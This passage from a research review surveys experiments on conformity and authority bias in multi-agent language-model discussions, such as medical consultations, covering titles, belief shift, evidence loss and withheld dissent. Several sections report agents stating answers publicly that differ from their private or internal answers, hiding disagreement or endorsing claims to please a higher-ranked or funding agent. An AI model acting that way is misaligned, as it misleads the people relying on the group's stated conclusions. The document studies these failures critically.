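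They measured how far each description moved the model towards the peer's answer, using the adoption margin:

*m* = log p(Y) − log p(X)

p(Y) and p(X) are the probabilities that the model gives to the peer's answer and to its own, and the logarithm is natural. The margin is a log-odds, which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and positive when the peer's is more likely. Adding 0.56 to the margin multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.75. If these are the only two possible answers, that raises the probability of the peer's answer from 50% to 64%. The same shift raises a probability of 10% to only 16%, so a clear shift in log-odds can leave the stated answer unchanged.

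| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person to professor, record unknown | +0.077 | +0.011 | +0.793 |
| Poor to strong record, ordinary person | +0.560 | +0.876 | +1.905 |
| No description to professor with a poor record | −0.203 | −0.985 | −0.966 |
| Ordinary person to professor, both with a poor record | +0.010 | −0.383 | −0.097 |

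In all three models, the peer's record mattered more than its title. If a model had a 50% chance of choosing the peer's answer, adding the professor's title would put that chance at 52% in Qwen, 50% in Llama and 69% in Gemma. Changing the record from poor to strong would instead put it at 64%, 71% and 87%. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description, and in Llama and Gemma even less than an ordinary person with an equally poor record.

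The two changes are not quite comparable, because the record goes from bad to good while the title goes from neutral to impressive. A change from an unknown record to a strong one would match the title change more closely, and would probably have a smaller effect than a change from poor to strong. Batra and colleagues partly addressed this by altering the models' internal states directly and scaling the two changes to the same size. The record still had 3.7 to 4.4 times the effect of the title in Qwen, about 14 times in Llama and 1.4 times in Gemma. Llama's ratio is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 7 to 70) because the title had almost no effect in that model.

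The order of the two effects is therefore better established than their size. Each model also read a description of a record instead of observing one over time. The first row of the table is the most relevant to the medical systems, because an agent named Radiologist has a title but no known record. If agents in those systems respond as these models did, the title alone might matter a lot in a system built on Gemma and hardly at all in one built on Llama.

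### When following a good record is reasonable

Suppose the Internist is right in 70% of cases like this one and the Radiologist in 90%, and they disagree about a question with two possible answers. If their mistakes are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, then:

odds that the Radiologist is right = (0.9 / 0.1) / (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 3.9

That is a probability of about 79%, so the Internist should switch. If the Radiologist is right in only 60% of cases, the probability falls to 39% and the Internist should not switch. The better record adds 1.8 to the log-odds. Gemma's shift between a poor record and a strong one was about as large (1.9), and the shifts for Qwen and Llama were much smaller. But "strong" and "poor" have no agreed percentages, so the comparison can't show that any model overreacted or underreacted.

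A longer record should also carry more weight than a short one. With no prior information about a peer, a standard estimate of its accuracy after *k* correct answers in a row is (*k* + 1) / (*k* + 2), which gives 67% after one and 86% after five. So an Internist that is right 70% of the time should keep its own answer after one round and follow the peer after five. Deference can therefore rise over rounds without bias, and part of the rise under BenchForm's Trust protocol is what a sensible agent would show if it knew its peers had been right.

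BenchForm gives the subject model no feedback on whether earlier answers were correct, so the history shows only that its peers agreed with it. Agreement is weaker evidence of the peers' accuracy than a marked record would be, especially when the agents are copies of one model.

Trust in another agent's record becomes bias when an agent relies on the record instead of evidence it could check. In the invented case, if the Radiologist had read five scans correctly, the Internist would have a reason to take its claim about the appendix seriously, but not to repeat the claim after reading a line that contradicts it. A record can also be irrelevant, for example if the Radiologist earned it on chest X-rays and now recommends an operation.

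Influence can come from ability as well as reputation. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities* (Ko et al., 2026) found that an agent's accuracy fell when the peers misleading it were more capable or argued at greater length. An agent with a good record will often be more capable too, so a test of trust has to keep the arguments the same and change only what the other agents know about the record. Removing names would prevent agents from connecting a record with the agent that earned it, whether or not that agent deserved to be followed.

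Justified trust of this kind can hardly explain the rise in the medical audit. An agent earns a record when the answers to earlier cases become known, but in systems such as MedAgents every round concerns the same patient. Nobody reveals the diagnosis between rounds, so the agents have no more evidence of the Radiologist's accuracy in round 3 than in round 1. At most, an agent could mistake the others' growing agreement with the Radiologist for proof that the Radiologist was right, which would be conformity rather than learning from a record.

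## Longer transcripts and lost evidence

The text that the agents read changes between rounds of a medical consultation. It usually gets longer, and the original evidence may make up a smaller share of it or drop out. Either change can happen without the other. An agent can reread the whole case alongside a long transcript, or read a short summary that leaves the case out.

### Beliefs before and after a long task

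Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question that made them choose between two opposing statements, gave them a task that filled their prompts with text, and then asked the question again. The belief shift is the share of cases in which the model's choice changed.

In two of the four tasks, one model tried to change another's mind over ten rounds. The two models came from different families and discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model accepted and the other refused. In debate, each model defended its own side. In persuasion, one model tried to convince the other using an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In the other two tasks, models answered 51 survey questions about politics before and after reading up to 80,000 words of a political work or researching it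 on the web.

| Belief shift, in per cent | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

None of the tasks fills the prompt with neutral text, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. GPT-5's 1.7% after web research suggests it rarely changes its survey answers at random. Its answers to the moral dilemmas may be less stable, because the researchers designed the dilemmas to have no obviously correct answer.

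### Persuasion and length

GPT-5 changed its choice four times as often after ten rounds of debate as after reading a book, even though the book is usually much longer. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that arguments aimed at the model matter more than the amount of text.

One persuasion technique was to cite respected or high-status people who held the persuader's view. It shifted GPT-5's choice in 64.4% of cases and Claude's in 15.1%, but presenting facts shifted both models' choices more often. The technique worked slightly better than facts on DeepSeek and equally well on GPT-OSS. The persuader had no title of its own, so this tests appeals to authority rather than deference to an agent's role.

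Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude. The models' stated beliefs shifted early and then changed little, but their behaviour kept changing. The researchers measured behaviour by giving a model a decision to make, for example as a city official deciding whether a protest performance could go ahead, and having another model judge which side the decision favoured. So when stated verdicts level off, as they did in the conversations between evaluators, what the agents would do could still be changing.

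In the reading task, longer extracts from two conservative works produced larger shifts in the models' beliefs. With two progressive works, beliefs shifted early or hardly at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they could shift further in the conservative direction. Longer extracts also contain more arguments, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

In another test, Geng and colleagues either removed the sentences most relevant to each survey question from a work or showed the model only those sentences. After reading three conservative works in full, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90.0% of cases, and it did so just as often when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. They conclude that a text's overall framing shifts beliefs more than its statements on the topic.

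But Grok also changed its answer in 76.7% of cases after reading only the ten most relevant sentences. There were 30 cases, ten questions for each of three works, so this result differs from the full-text result by four cases. Grok evidently didn't need a long text to change its answer. This fits Bertalanič and Fortuna's control, in which reasoning about unrelated problems lengthened the prompt without raising agreement.

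Repetition can also make agents stop doing the task. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), agents completed factual statements alongside scripted peers. When the prompt repeated every earlier round word for word, agents running on the small model Qwen3.5-4B were answering "correct" or "identical" by round 3 instead of completing the statement. The researchers therefore replaced earlier rounds with one-line summaries from a moderator.

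An automatic scorer could mistake "correct" for agreement with the peers when the agent may only be continuing a repetitive pattern. The summaries prevent this, but they change more than the prompt's length.

### Drift that levels off

If length itself steadily pulled models off course, their behaviour should get worse as a conversation continues. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it did not. They compared three models with GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation along with the original goal. At each turn, both the tested model and GPT-4.1 assign a probability to every token that could come next, and the researchers calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

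*D* = sum over all tokens of *q* × log(*q* / *p*)

Here *q* is the tested model's probability and *p* is GPT-4.1's. If the models agree exactly, *D* is 0. If the tested model gives two possible tokens 90% and 10% while GPT-4.1 gives each 50%, *D* is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

The tested models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2-7B. In one task, they rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules on length and tone, while new requests, such as adding a personal anecdote, increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated around a level that differed between models, rather than growing without limit. In the customer conversations, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%.

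Dongre and colleagues explain the levelling off with an equation for the change from one turn to the next:

*D*(*t* + 1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *D*(*t*)

They interpret a negative *b* as a force that pulls the divergence back to the level −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4.

*b* can be negative without any such force. If the divergence varies at random around a fixed average, a high value will tend to be followed by a lower one, and *b* will be about −1. The estimates for Llama 3.1 70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. For the 8B model with reminders, *b* was −2.44. Taken literally, that would make each deviation from the level 1.44 times as large as the last, so the level would not be stable. The steadiness of the measured divergence is better evidence than the fitted equation.

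Even so, this measure could miss an increase in deference. GPT-4.1 reads the same transcript as the tested model, so if a long conversation made both models more likely to follow a Judge, the divergence between them could stay the same. The results are evidence against the idea that models inevitably drift further from their instructions as a conversation grows, but not against both models becoming more deferential.

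### Tracking facts through a discussion

Evidence can disappear from a discussion even when the prompts stay short. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework called DelibTrace to measure this loss. GPT-5 first breaks the background of an issue into at most 15 short factual statements, then labels as critical those whose omission could change how someone judges the issue. Human annotators matched these labels about 77% of the time, so the line between critical and minor facts is somewhat uncertain.

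GPT-5 next divides the facts into four overlapping sets, so that the group has all the facts but no single agent does. Each agent also receives a starting position, yes or no, and writes a post that mentions all its facts. Over three rounds, the agents read one another's posts and revise their own. After each round, a language model checks which of the original facts still appear in at least one post.

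The cases were 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news issues. When every agent could read every other agent's posts, these shares of the critical facts survived somewhere in the group:

| Model and cases | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, moral disputes | 79.0% | 60.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1, news | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3, moral disputes | 92.9% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
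| Gemini 3, news | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5, moral disputes | 95.2% | 85.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, news | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

GPT-4.1's losses on the news issues were slightly higher, at just over 72%, when each agent could read only its neighbours' posts in a chain or a tree.

Much of the loss is due to the prompt. From round 1 onwards, an agent sees the question, its own previous post and the other agents' posts, but not its original list of facts. Once a fact has disappeared from every post, no agent can bring it back. Agents are supposed to keep their facts as far as possible, but also to write a single paragraph, which leaves little room for details. If a medical system showed agents the full case in every round, they could recover facts they had left out.

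Rewriting alone caused only part of the loss, and reading peers' posts greatly increased it. In the equivalent of a reflection control, GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts on the news issues three times without reading any others. The group lost 19.2% of its critical facts, compared with 67.8% in the full discussion.

Wan and colleagues report even larger losses for individual agents, from 60.5% to 84.8%, but these figures also rise when an agent adds new facts to its post. The score divides the number of facts that appear in both the agent's original set and its new post by the number that appear in either. An agent that keeps all six of its facts and adds six new ones would score 6/12, or 50%, as if it had lost half its evidence. The figures for the whole group don't have this problem, because the group starts with every fact.

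Lost evidence can't explain convergence on its own. When GPT-4.1 agents were prompted to be stubborn, they kept more of their disagreement but lost facts almost as quickly as they did without that instruction.

The lost facts could affect a group's conclusions. GPT-5 judged that the facts left after three rounds would give a misleading picture of 58.4% of the news issues and 64.5% of the moral disputes, up from 33.9% and 31.0% after one round. In a separate test, groups reached the wrong verdict in 19.2% of the cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. Wan and colleagues attribute these errors to lost facts, but conformity could also have caused some of them.

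### What a synthesizer has left

In the invented case, the ultrasound report describes the appendix as normal. Details like this seem especially likely to be lost. In DelibTrace, the facts that survived averaged 2.73 on a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (highly condensed information), while the lost ones averaged 2.33. By contrast, a synthesizer can state in a few words that the Radiologist favours appendicitis or that two of three agents agree.

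A synthesizer that no longer sees the case might therefore rely on roles and counts because it has little else to use. Authority bias would then rise over successive rounds even if the synthesizer's tendency to defer stayed constant. DelibTrace doesn't test this hypothesis, since its agents had no professional titles and no synthesizer merged their posts.

The timing is at least plausible. On the news issues, GPT-4.1's groups had lost 34% of the critical facts after the first round, 57% after the second and 68% after the third. The first and last figures are close to the audit's 35% and 69%, but probably by coincidence. The audit measured how synthesizers justified their conclusions, not how many facts survived, and Qwen 3.5's groups lost only 8%, 20% and 28% of the same facts.

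Agents without evidence might also fall back on the answer their model would give on its own. In 59% to 76% of cases in DelibTrace, the final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. Chance alone would produce a match in half of cases if the yes and no answers were evenly balanced. A synthesizer without the case text might pick the most likely diagnosis according to its model, regardless of the Radiologist's title.

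A false claim can also spread without any authority behind it. Wan and colleagues gave one GPT-4.1 agent invented information about a news story and gave the others true facts. The false information appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, although GPT-4.1 had recognised every false claim when it could read the full article. Only 19.3% of the critical facts survived these discussions. The researchers compare this with 46.5% in ordinary discussions, but that figure matches their result for the moral disputes. Their figure for news was 32.2%, so the false information seems to have caused a smaller drop than their comparison implies.

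Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving a synthesizer the same messages with or without the case text, and with or without the agents' titles. If lost evidence causes the rise, the titles should matter more in later rounds when the case text is missing, and restoring the text should reduce their effect. The result might still not apply to all the medical systems in the audit. A synthesizer can fail to check an image or case text that is in its prompt, and lost evidence would not explain that failure.

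### Is a growing transcript necessary or sufficient?

Agents can converge without a growing transcript. In the twelve-round debates that Batra and colleagues ran, nearly all groups became unanimous although each agent read only the latest responses. The responses did lengthen between rounds 1 and 11, by an average of 224 characters for Qwen and 573 for Llama. With three responses in each prompt, Llama's prompts grew by about 1,700 characters, far less than eleven rounds of accumulated messages would add.

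The agents in DelibTrace also saw only the latest posts, and those running on GPT-4.1 moved closer together in every round. In both designs, an agent can repeat an old argument in its new message, so earlier rounds still have some influence. But a group can converge without the full transcript remaining in the prompt.

Agreement also doesn't always rise as the transcript grows. In the twelve-turn conversations between evaluators, it levelled off while the chat log kept growing. This counts against accumulation only if the agents read the whole log, and in most of those conversations agreement had little room to rise further.

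The persuasion experiments by Geng and colleagues partly avoid the second problem. Claude's stated beliefs also shifted early, and after ten rounds of persuasion with facts it had changed its choice in only 27.2% of cases, which left many beliefs that could still have changed.

Equals can thus converge without accumulation, and accumulation alone doesn't seem to be enough to keep stated agreement rising. Neither finding rules out that accumulation contributes to authority bias, because the debaters had no titles and the evaluators had no synthesizer.

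A direct test would run the same medical discussion between titled agents in two versions. Both would include the complete case text, but one would show the agents the full transcript and the other only the latest round. If authority bias rose equally in both, the older messages would not be contributing to the rise. A third version that removed the case text after the first round would show how much the agents' deference depends on losing the evidence.

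## Agents that do not state their disagreement

Agents see only what other agents write, so an unstated objection can't influence them. In the invented case, the Surgeon answered B twice and then switched to A. Even if the Surgeon would still have answered B in private, the synthesizer would report that all three agents voted for A, and in a fourth round the Internist would see no sign of doubt about the diagnosis.

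*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when unstated disagreement stops a group from correcting a wrong majority. In the model, agents choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the others' public answers.

### Four behaviours and a threshold

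In every round, an agent compares its private answer with the majority of the public answers it can see. Four behaviours then determine what happens:

1. **Withholding dissent.** If the majority disagrees with the agent, the agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*. Otherwise it states its own.
2. **Internalizing a stated answer.** An agent that has withheld its dissent adopts the majority's answer privately as well, with probability *a*.
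3. **Reconsidering after seeing dissent.** An agent that states its own answer may think again. The probability grows with the share of visible answers that differ from its own, and reaches ρ when all of them do.
4. **Correcting towards the truth.** An agent that reconsiders ends on the right answer with probability *r*, and on the wrong one otherwise.

The last two combine into a net correction rate, which the paper writes as γ and which is *g* here:

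*g* = ρ × (2*r* − 1)

If agents reconsider with probability 0.25 when everyone disagrees with them, and end on the right answer 90% of the time, then *g* = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

A group finds it hardest to recover when almost all of its agents are wrong. Suppose 100 agents in a much larger group have the right answer, with *g* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3. At a withholding rate of 0.4, 40 of them state the majority's wrong answer, and 12 of those come to hold it privately. The other 60 state the right answer. On average, their dissent wins over 13.5 of the wrong agents by prompting them to reconsider, while 1.5 of the 60 persuade themselves that the right answer is wrong. The net gain of 12 offsets the 12 lost among the agents that withheld their disagreement.

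| Withholding rate | Lost after withholding | Net gain from stated dissent | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 16 | +10 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 8 | −10 |

The critical withholding rate is the one at which losses and gains balance:

*c*\* = *g* / (*g* + *a*) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4

A small minority with the right answer grows if the group is below the threshold, but above it the minority shrinks and the group settles on the wrong answer. A group above the threshold can still end up right if enough of its agents start out right. In the full model, agents react to a statement one round later, which changes how fast the minority grows or shrinks but not the threshold.

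In this model, unstated disagreement causes no lasting harm unless agents also internalize what they say. With *a* = 0, the critical rate is 1, because agents that don't state their disagreement still believe the right answer and may state it in a later round.

As in Okawa's model, constant rates are enough to make agreement with a wrong majority rise from round to round. The threshold exists only when each agent sees at least three others, so there is no threshold in the invented case, which has only three agents.

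### Estimating the rates from conversations

Mansuri and colleagues compared real agents with the model using a "hidden profile" task, in which the group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know. Five agents choose between two job candidates, and the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. All five read a briefing that lists three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent also has private notes with one more finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it counts four against three and picks the weaker candidate. A few agents have enough private notes to choose correctly on their own.

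The agents answer independently and then discuss for three rounds. In each round, an agent states a recommendation and may reveal one of its private notes. In a separate call with the same information, the model gives an answer that nobody else will see.

An agent has an opportunity to dissent whenever its last private answer differs from the visible majority's. The withholding rate is the share of these opportunities in which the agent states the majority's answer. The internalization rate is the share of those cases of withheld dissent in which the agent's new private answer also matches the majority's. The net correction rate compares how often agents facing dissent switch from a wrong answer to the right one with how often they switch from right to wrong. Mansuri and colleagues estimated all three with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each rate.

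The term "withholding" is misleading because it also covers rounds in which the agent's private answer changed. Suppose an agent has ten opportunities to dissent and states the majority's answer in six of them, and in four of those six its private answer has also changed. The estimates are then *c* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.67, but the agent hid a disagreement only twice. In the other four cases, another agent's evidence may have convinced it. In models that reason before answering, the private answer had also changed in most of the rounds counted as withholding. Hidden disagreement appeared mainly in GPT-4o-mini and in groups told to value cohesion.

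The internalization rate also depends on how researchers ask for the answers. When an agent gave its public and private answers in one reply, the private answer had usually not yet moved to the majority, so that round counted as withholding without internalization. A lower *a* means a higher *c*\*, so changing the question format can change where a group stands relative to its threshold.

Correction is just as hard to measure, because GPT-4o-mini changed its private answers whether or not it saw any dissent. Agents that Hao and colleagues asked to reconsider alone also changed their answers. The estimated *g* therefore describes how answers changed, without isolating the effect of dissent.

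The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and the much older GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B. Besides their own task, they used HiddenBench (group puzzles with divided clues), MuSiQue (questions that combine facts from several documents) and MedEInst (diagnoses in which one altered finding changes the right answer). They measured the gain from discussion as the group's final accuracy minus the accuracy of a vote taken beforehand.

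On three of the four benchmarks, the gain shrank as the withholding rate rose relative to the threshold. The pattern held when the rates came from one set of tasks and the gain from another. On the fourth benchmark, MuSiQue, the net correction rate was negative in every setting, so the model predicted no recovery, but discussion still helped.

Elsewhere, the model also underestimated how often groups overturned a wrong majority. Groups usually did so after private clues had reached everyone, but the model leaves out evidence and includes only the agents' answers. Withholding a finding may therefore do as much harm as withholding a conclusion.

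### Telling agents to disagree

Mansuri and colleagues ran each group under three conditions. In one, they asked agents to be honest and told them that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." In another, they told agents to defer to the emerging consensus unless certain it was wrong, and warned that contradicting the group in public had negative consequences. In the third, they gave neither instruction.

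Agents withheld least under the honesty instruction and most under the cohesion instruction, and discussion helped more when they withheld less. The benchmark affected withholding about as much as the instruction did. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option, and most on the medical cases, where most private clues are neutral and even the crucial one is weak evidence compared with the shared case description.

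Models that reason before answering withheld less disagreement than the others, but they stayed above their thresholds under all three instructions because their private answers so often moved to the majority along with their public ones. Turning reasoning off had no consistent effect on withholding, but it raised net correction and the gain from discussion in all six models tested, while internalization fell or stayed the same. With Gemini, the researchers could only turn reasoning down.

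That is surprising, since reasoning normally makes a model more accurate. One explanation is that the reasoning models mostly revealed notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini more often revealed enough evidence to settle the question. It used that evidence less well, but it gained more from discussion than the stronger models did.

A more direct experiment controlled the public answers of four of the models. In one version, the researchers replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, so that no agent could withhold its disagreement. As a result, only the GPT-4o-mini groups gained more from discussion. The other three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Ling 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private, so there was hardly any hidden disagreement to reveal.

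In the opposite version, every agent had to state the visible majority's answer, and the gain nearly disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score was based on each group's final public answers, and a group whose members must repeat the majority's answer can hardly overturn it.

Forcing an agent to disagree may not achieve much either. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that in mixed-model committees of two agents, agents facing forced opposition changed their answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without it. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) proposes a gentler version for medical teams, in which an added agent's dissent varies in strength with the difficulty of the case and how far the others agree. This agent can prompt the team to look again, but it doesn't bring out objections that other agents haven't stated.

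### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou looked inside the models rather than relying on private answers, which agents still write in response to a prompt. They used statements that take two steps to complete, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is ...". The model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Spain, which Ni and Zou call the bridge, does not appear in the conversation.

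An agent first completes the statement alone. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, for example Rome, and the agent answers again. Just before its second answer begins, the researchers use a method they call the Jacobian lens to translate the model's internal state, a long list of numbers at each layer of the network, into a ranking of words the model is ready to produce. They count "Spain" as represented if it is among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000.

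The score is the rate at which the original bridge is represented minus the rate for an unrelated one, averaged over selected layers, so it is not quite a percentage of agents. A score of 0 means no trace of the premise beyond chance, and 1 would mean the premise was always present. In a second run of the test, the agent could not see its own first answer.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Premise score of those agents | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score of those agents |
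|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Many agents still had a different answer in their internal state from the one they stated. The high score for Qwen3.5-4B is based on only 54 cases, because few of its agents gave in. In a follow-up with this model that used summaries instead of repeated transcripts, agents that gave in every time scored 0.86 in round 1 and still scored 0.54 in round 3.

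Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own first answer from it made it eleven times as likely to give in. A system that shows agents only their peers' latest answers could therefore produce far more agreement than one that also shows them their own. The effect isn't general, because hiding the first answer made Llama less likely to give in.

Representing a premise is not the same as believing it, since the model could be working out the country again from the question, which it does even when it has never answered before. A low score also does not prove that an agent has changed its mind. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer whatever they thought, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero for the other models.

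Ni and Zou also tried to push agents back towards their original answer by strengthening the bridge inside the model. At the best setting, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of attempts with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. The method had no effect in Gemma or Llama. So the premise was still usable in at least one model, and perhaps two.

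### Scripted peers and free debate

The scripted peers are always unanimous and wrong, and they repeat the same sentence, so Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely for three rounds. On facts the models knew, agents rarely dropped a right answer for a peer's wrong one. Only Llama had enough agents that did this to analyse, with 29, while each other model had two to six. Those 29 scored 0.20, compared with 0.03 for Llama with scripted peers, but the prompts and the kinds of agents that gave in also differed.

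If agents that yield still represent the right premise, reading their internal states might recover right answers lost in the discussion. Ni and Zou tested this by giving each agent a "latent vote" for the candidate answer that ranked highest inside the model. After one round of debate, the latent votes were slightly less accurate than the stated answers in all four models. For example, the latent votes were 71% accurate and the stated answers 76% for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 69% and 71% for Llama.

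This would probably fail for three reasons. Few agents had abandoned a right answer, so there were few right answers to recover. Agents that yielded represented the bridge behind their peers' answer as well as their own, and the ranking doesn't show which one an agent would defend. An agent that was wrong from the start can also have a wrong answer at the top of its ranking.

With Qwen3.6-27B, latent votes were more accurate than stated answers in later rounds. Stated accuracy fell to 30% and then rose to 44%, while latent-vote accuracy stayed between 66% and 69%. Conformity hardly contributed to the drop in stated accuracy. Of 648 agents that had been right in round 1, two adopted a peer's answer and 414 switched to an answer no peer had given.

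### Silence that hides agreement

An agent can also change its mind without saying so. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while up to three of them kept repeating a false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer. They tested six models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

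With three agents repeating the false claim, the others gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In most of the other turns, they hedged or avoided the subject. The transcript therefore made the group look more independent than it was. An agent that disagrees with the majority only in private has the opposite effect. An open chat makes this gap between private and public answers more likely than the hidden profile task did, because agents no longer have to name an answer each round.

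Staying quiet also left the false claim unopposed. Agents that still had the right answer rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns.

The results give some support to the idea that agents internalize what they say. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that still gave the right answer in private before a round and then spoke first in that round. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8% had privately switched to it by the end of the round, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. But the agents that endorsed the claim may already have been wavering, so their statements may not have caused the switch.

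An agent's chance of switching in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent had privately switched to 66% when five or more had. This rise could reflect the influence of a growing majority, but it could also reflect question difficulty, because questions on which five agents have already switched are probably easier to get wrong. About 80% of the eventual switches had happened by round 4, so the total again rose early and then levelled off.

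### Groups told to fit in

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others support it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulated this with 20 agents discussing a policy such as a return to the office. Sixteen were told in their prompts that they privately opposed the policy, and four that they supported it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents did not oppose the policy in public.

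These agents were largely following instructions. Their prompts said that others seemed to support the policy, and that they "want to fit in and not be the difficult one". When YS removed both parts, the rate was still 52% to 92%, which YS takes as proof that conformity emerges from the interaction itself. But the prompt still described who had endorsed the policy, in scenarios written to make dissent socially risky. The agents' private opinions also came from the prompt, so the experiment shows much more about how models play people who risk something by dissenting than about how models behave when they aren't given such a role.

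The measure also uses a broad definition of conformity that includes neutral statements. It classifies statements by looking for words such as "oppose" or "reasonable", a method that matched human judgement in 82% of the scenarios checked.

YS then had one agent admit to serious concerns and ask whether anyone else felt the same. Four fifths of the group were supposed to agree with it, but opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in only 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o and in at most 26% with any other model. With Llama 3.3 70B, that share rose from 9% to 47% when the dissenter claimed that several others privately agreed.

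### Majority pressure and rank

Together, these experiments make it plausible that unstated disagreement strengthens a majority, since each silent agent adds to the agreement that the next one sees. It is less clear how much this matters in current systems. The newer models in the controlled test by Mansuri and colleagues seldom hid a disagreement, and their groups failed more often for other reasons: agents privately adopted the majority's answer and withheld useful evidence.

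Rank could add to this if agents were more reluctant to contradict a Radiologist than an equal. The withholding rate would then be higher whenever the titled agent sided with the majority, and a group could cross its threshold because of a job title. Mansuri and colleagues didn't test this, as their agents were all equals. YS varied the authority behind the policy, from a few people's casual remarks to an order from the top, and found no clear trend. Conformity was highest, at 88%, with the casual remarks. However, none of the agents in the discussion held that authority themselves.

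People conform more to others' expectations when others are watching, but few experiments with language models vary whether agents are watched, as *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues varied this in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), using pairs of agents in unequal roles. Each pair spent five rounds debating a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a research paper, and each agent also gave its decision off the record.

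When the prompt gave the agents only their roles, the more dependent agent's public and private decisions differed in 2.8% of turns, and more rounds didn't widen the gap. When the prompt added a reason to please the other agent, such as a past favour or future funding, they differed in 39.9% of turns. That rate ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A title without consequences thus rarely made agents hide what they thought. Medical systems usually resemble the roles-only condition, because an agent such as the Internist has a colleague with a title but no career to protect.

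*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, whose agent groups failed to combine their private evidence and performed about the same when a prompt gave them a hierarchy. Comparing an agent's public and private answers can reveal deference only if the agent defers in public but not in private. If the Radiologist's title also changes the Internist's private answer, the two answers match, and the Internist appears to have been persuaded rather than to have deferred.

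## Changing rank and removing names

Researchers can change an agent's rank, or hide who wrote each message, while keeping the evidence the same. This tests a title's influence more directly than comparing public and private answers does. If role labels cause authority bias, removing them should remove the authority's extra influence in every round.

### Surgical meetings under four kinds of chair

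In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department with seven agents and changed only the prompts of its chair and deputy. The agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord.

Five agents, including a radiologist and a neurologist, first report on the case. The researchers generated these reports once per case and replayed them word for word in every run. Next, the deputy raises options and objections, and a rehabilitation physician argues for treatment without surgery. The chair then makes a decision, such as ordering an operation now or asking for more tests first. If it can't decide, the discussion continues for one more round. The chair and deputy ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

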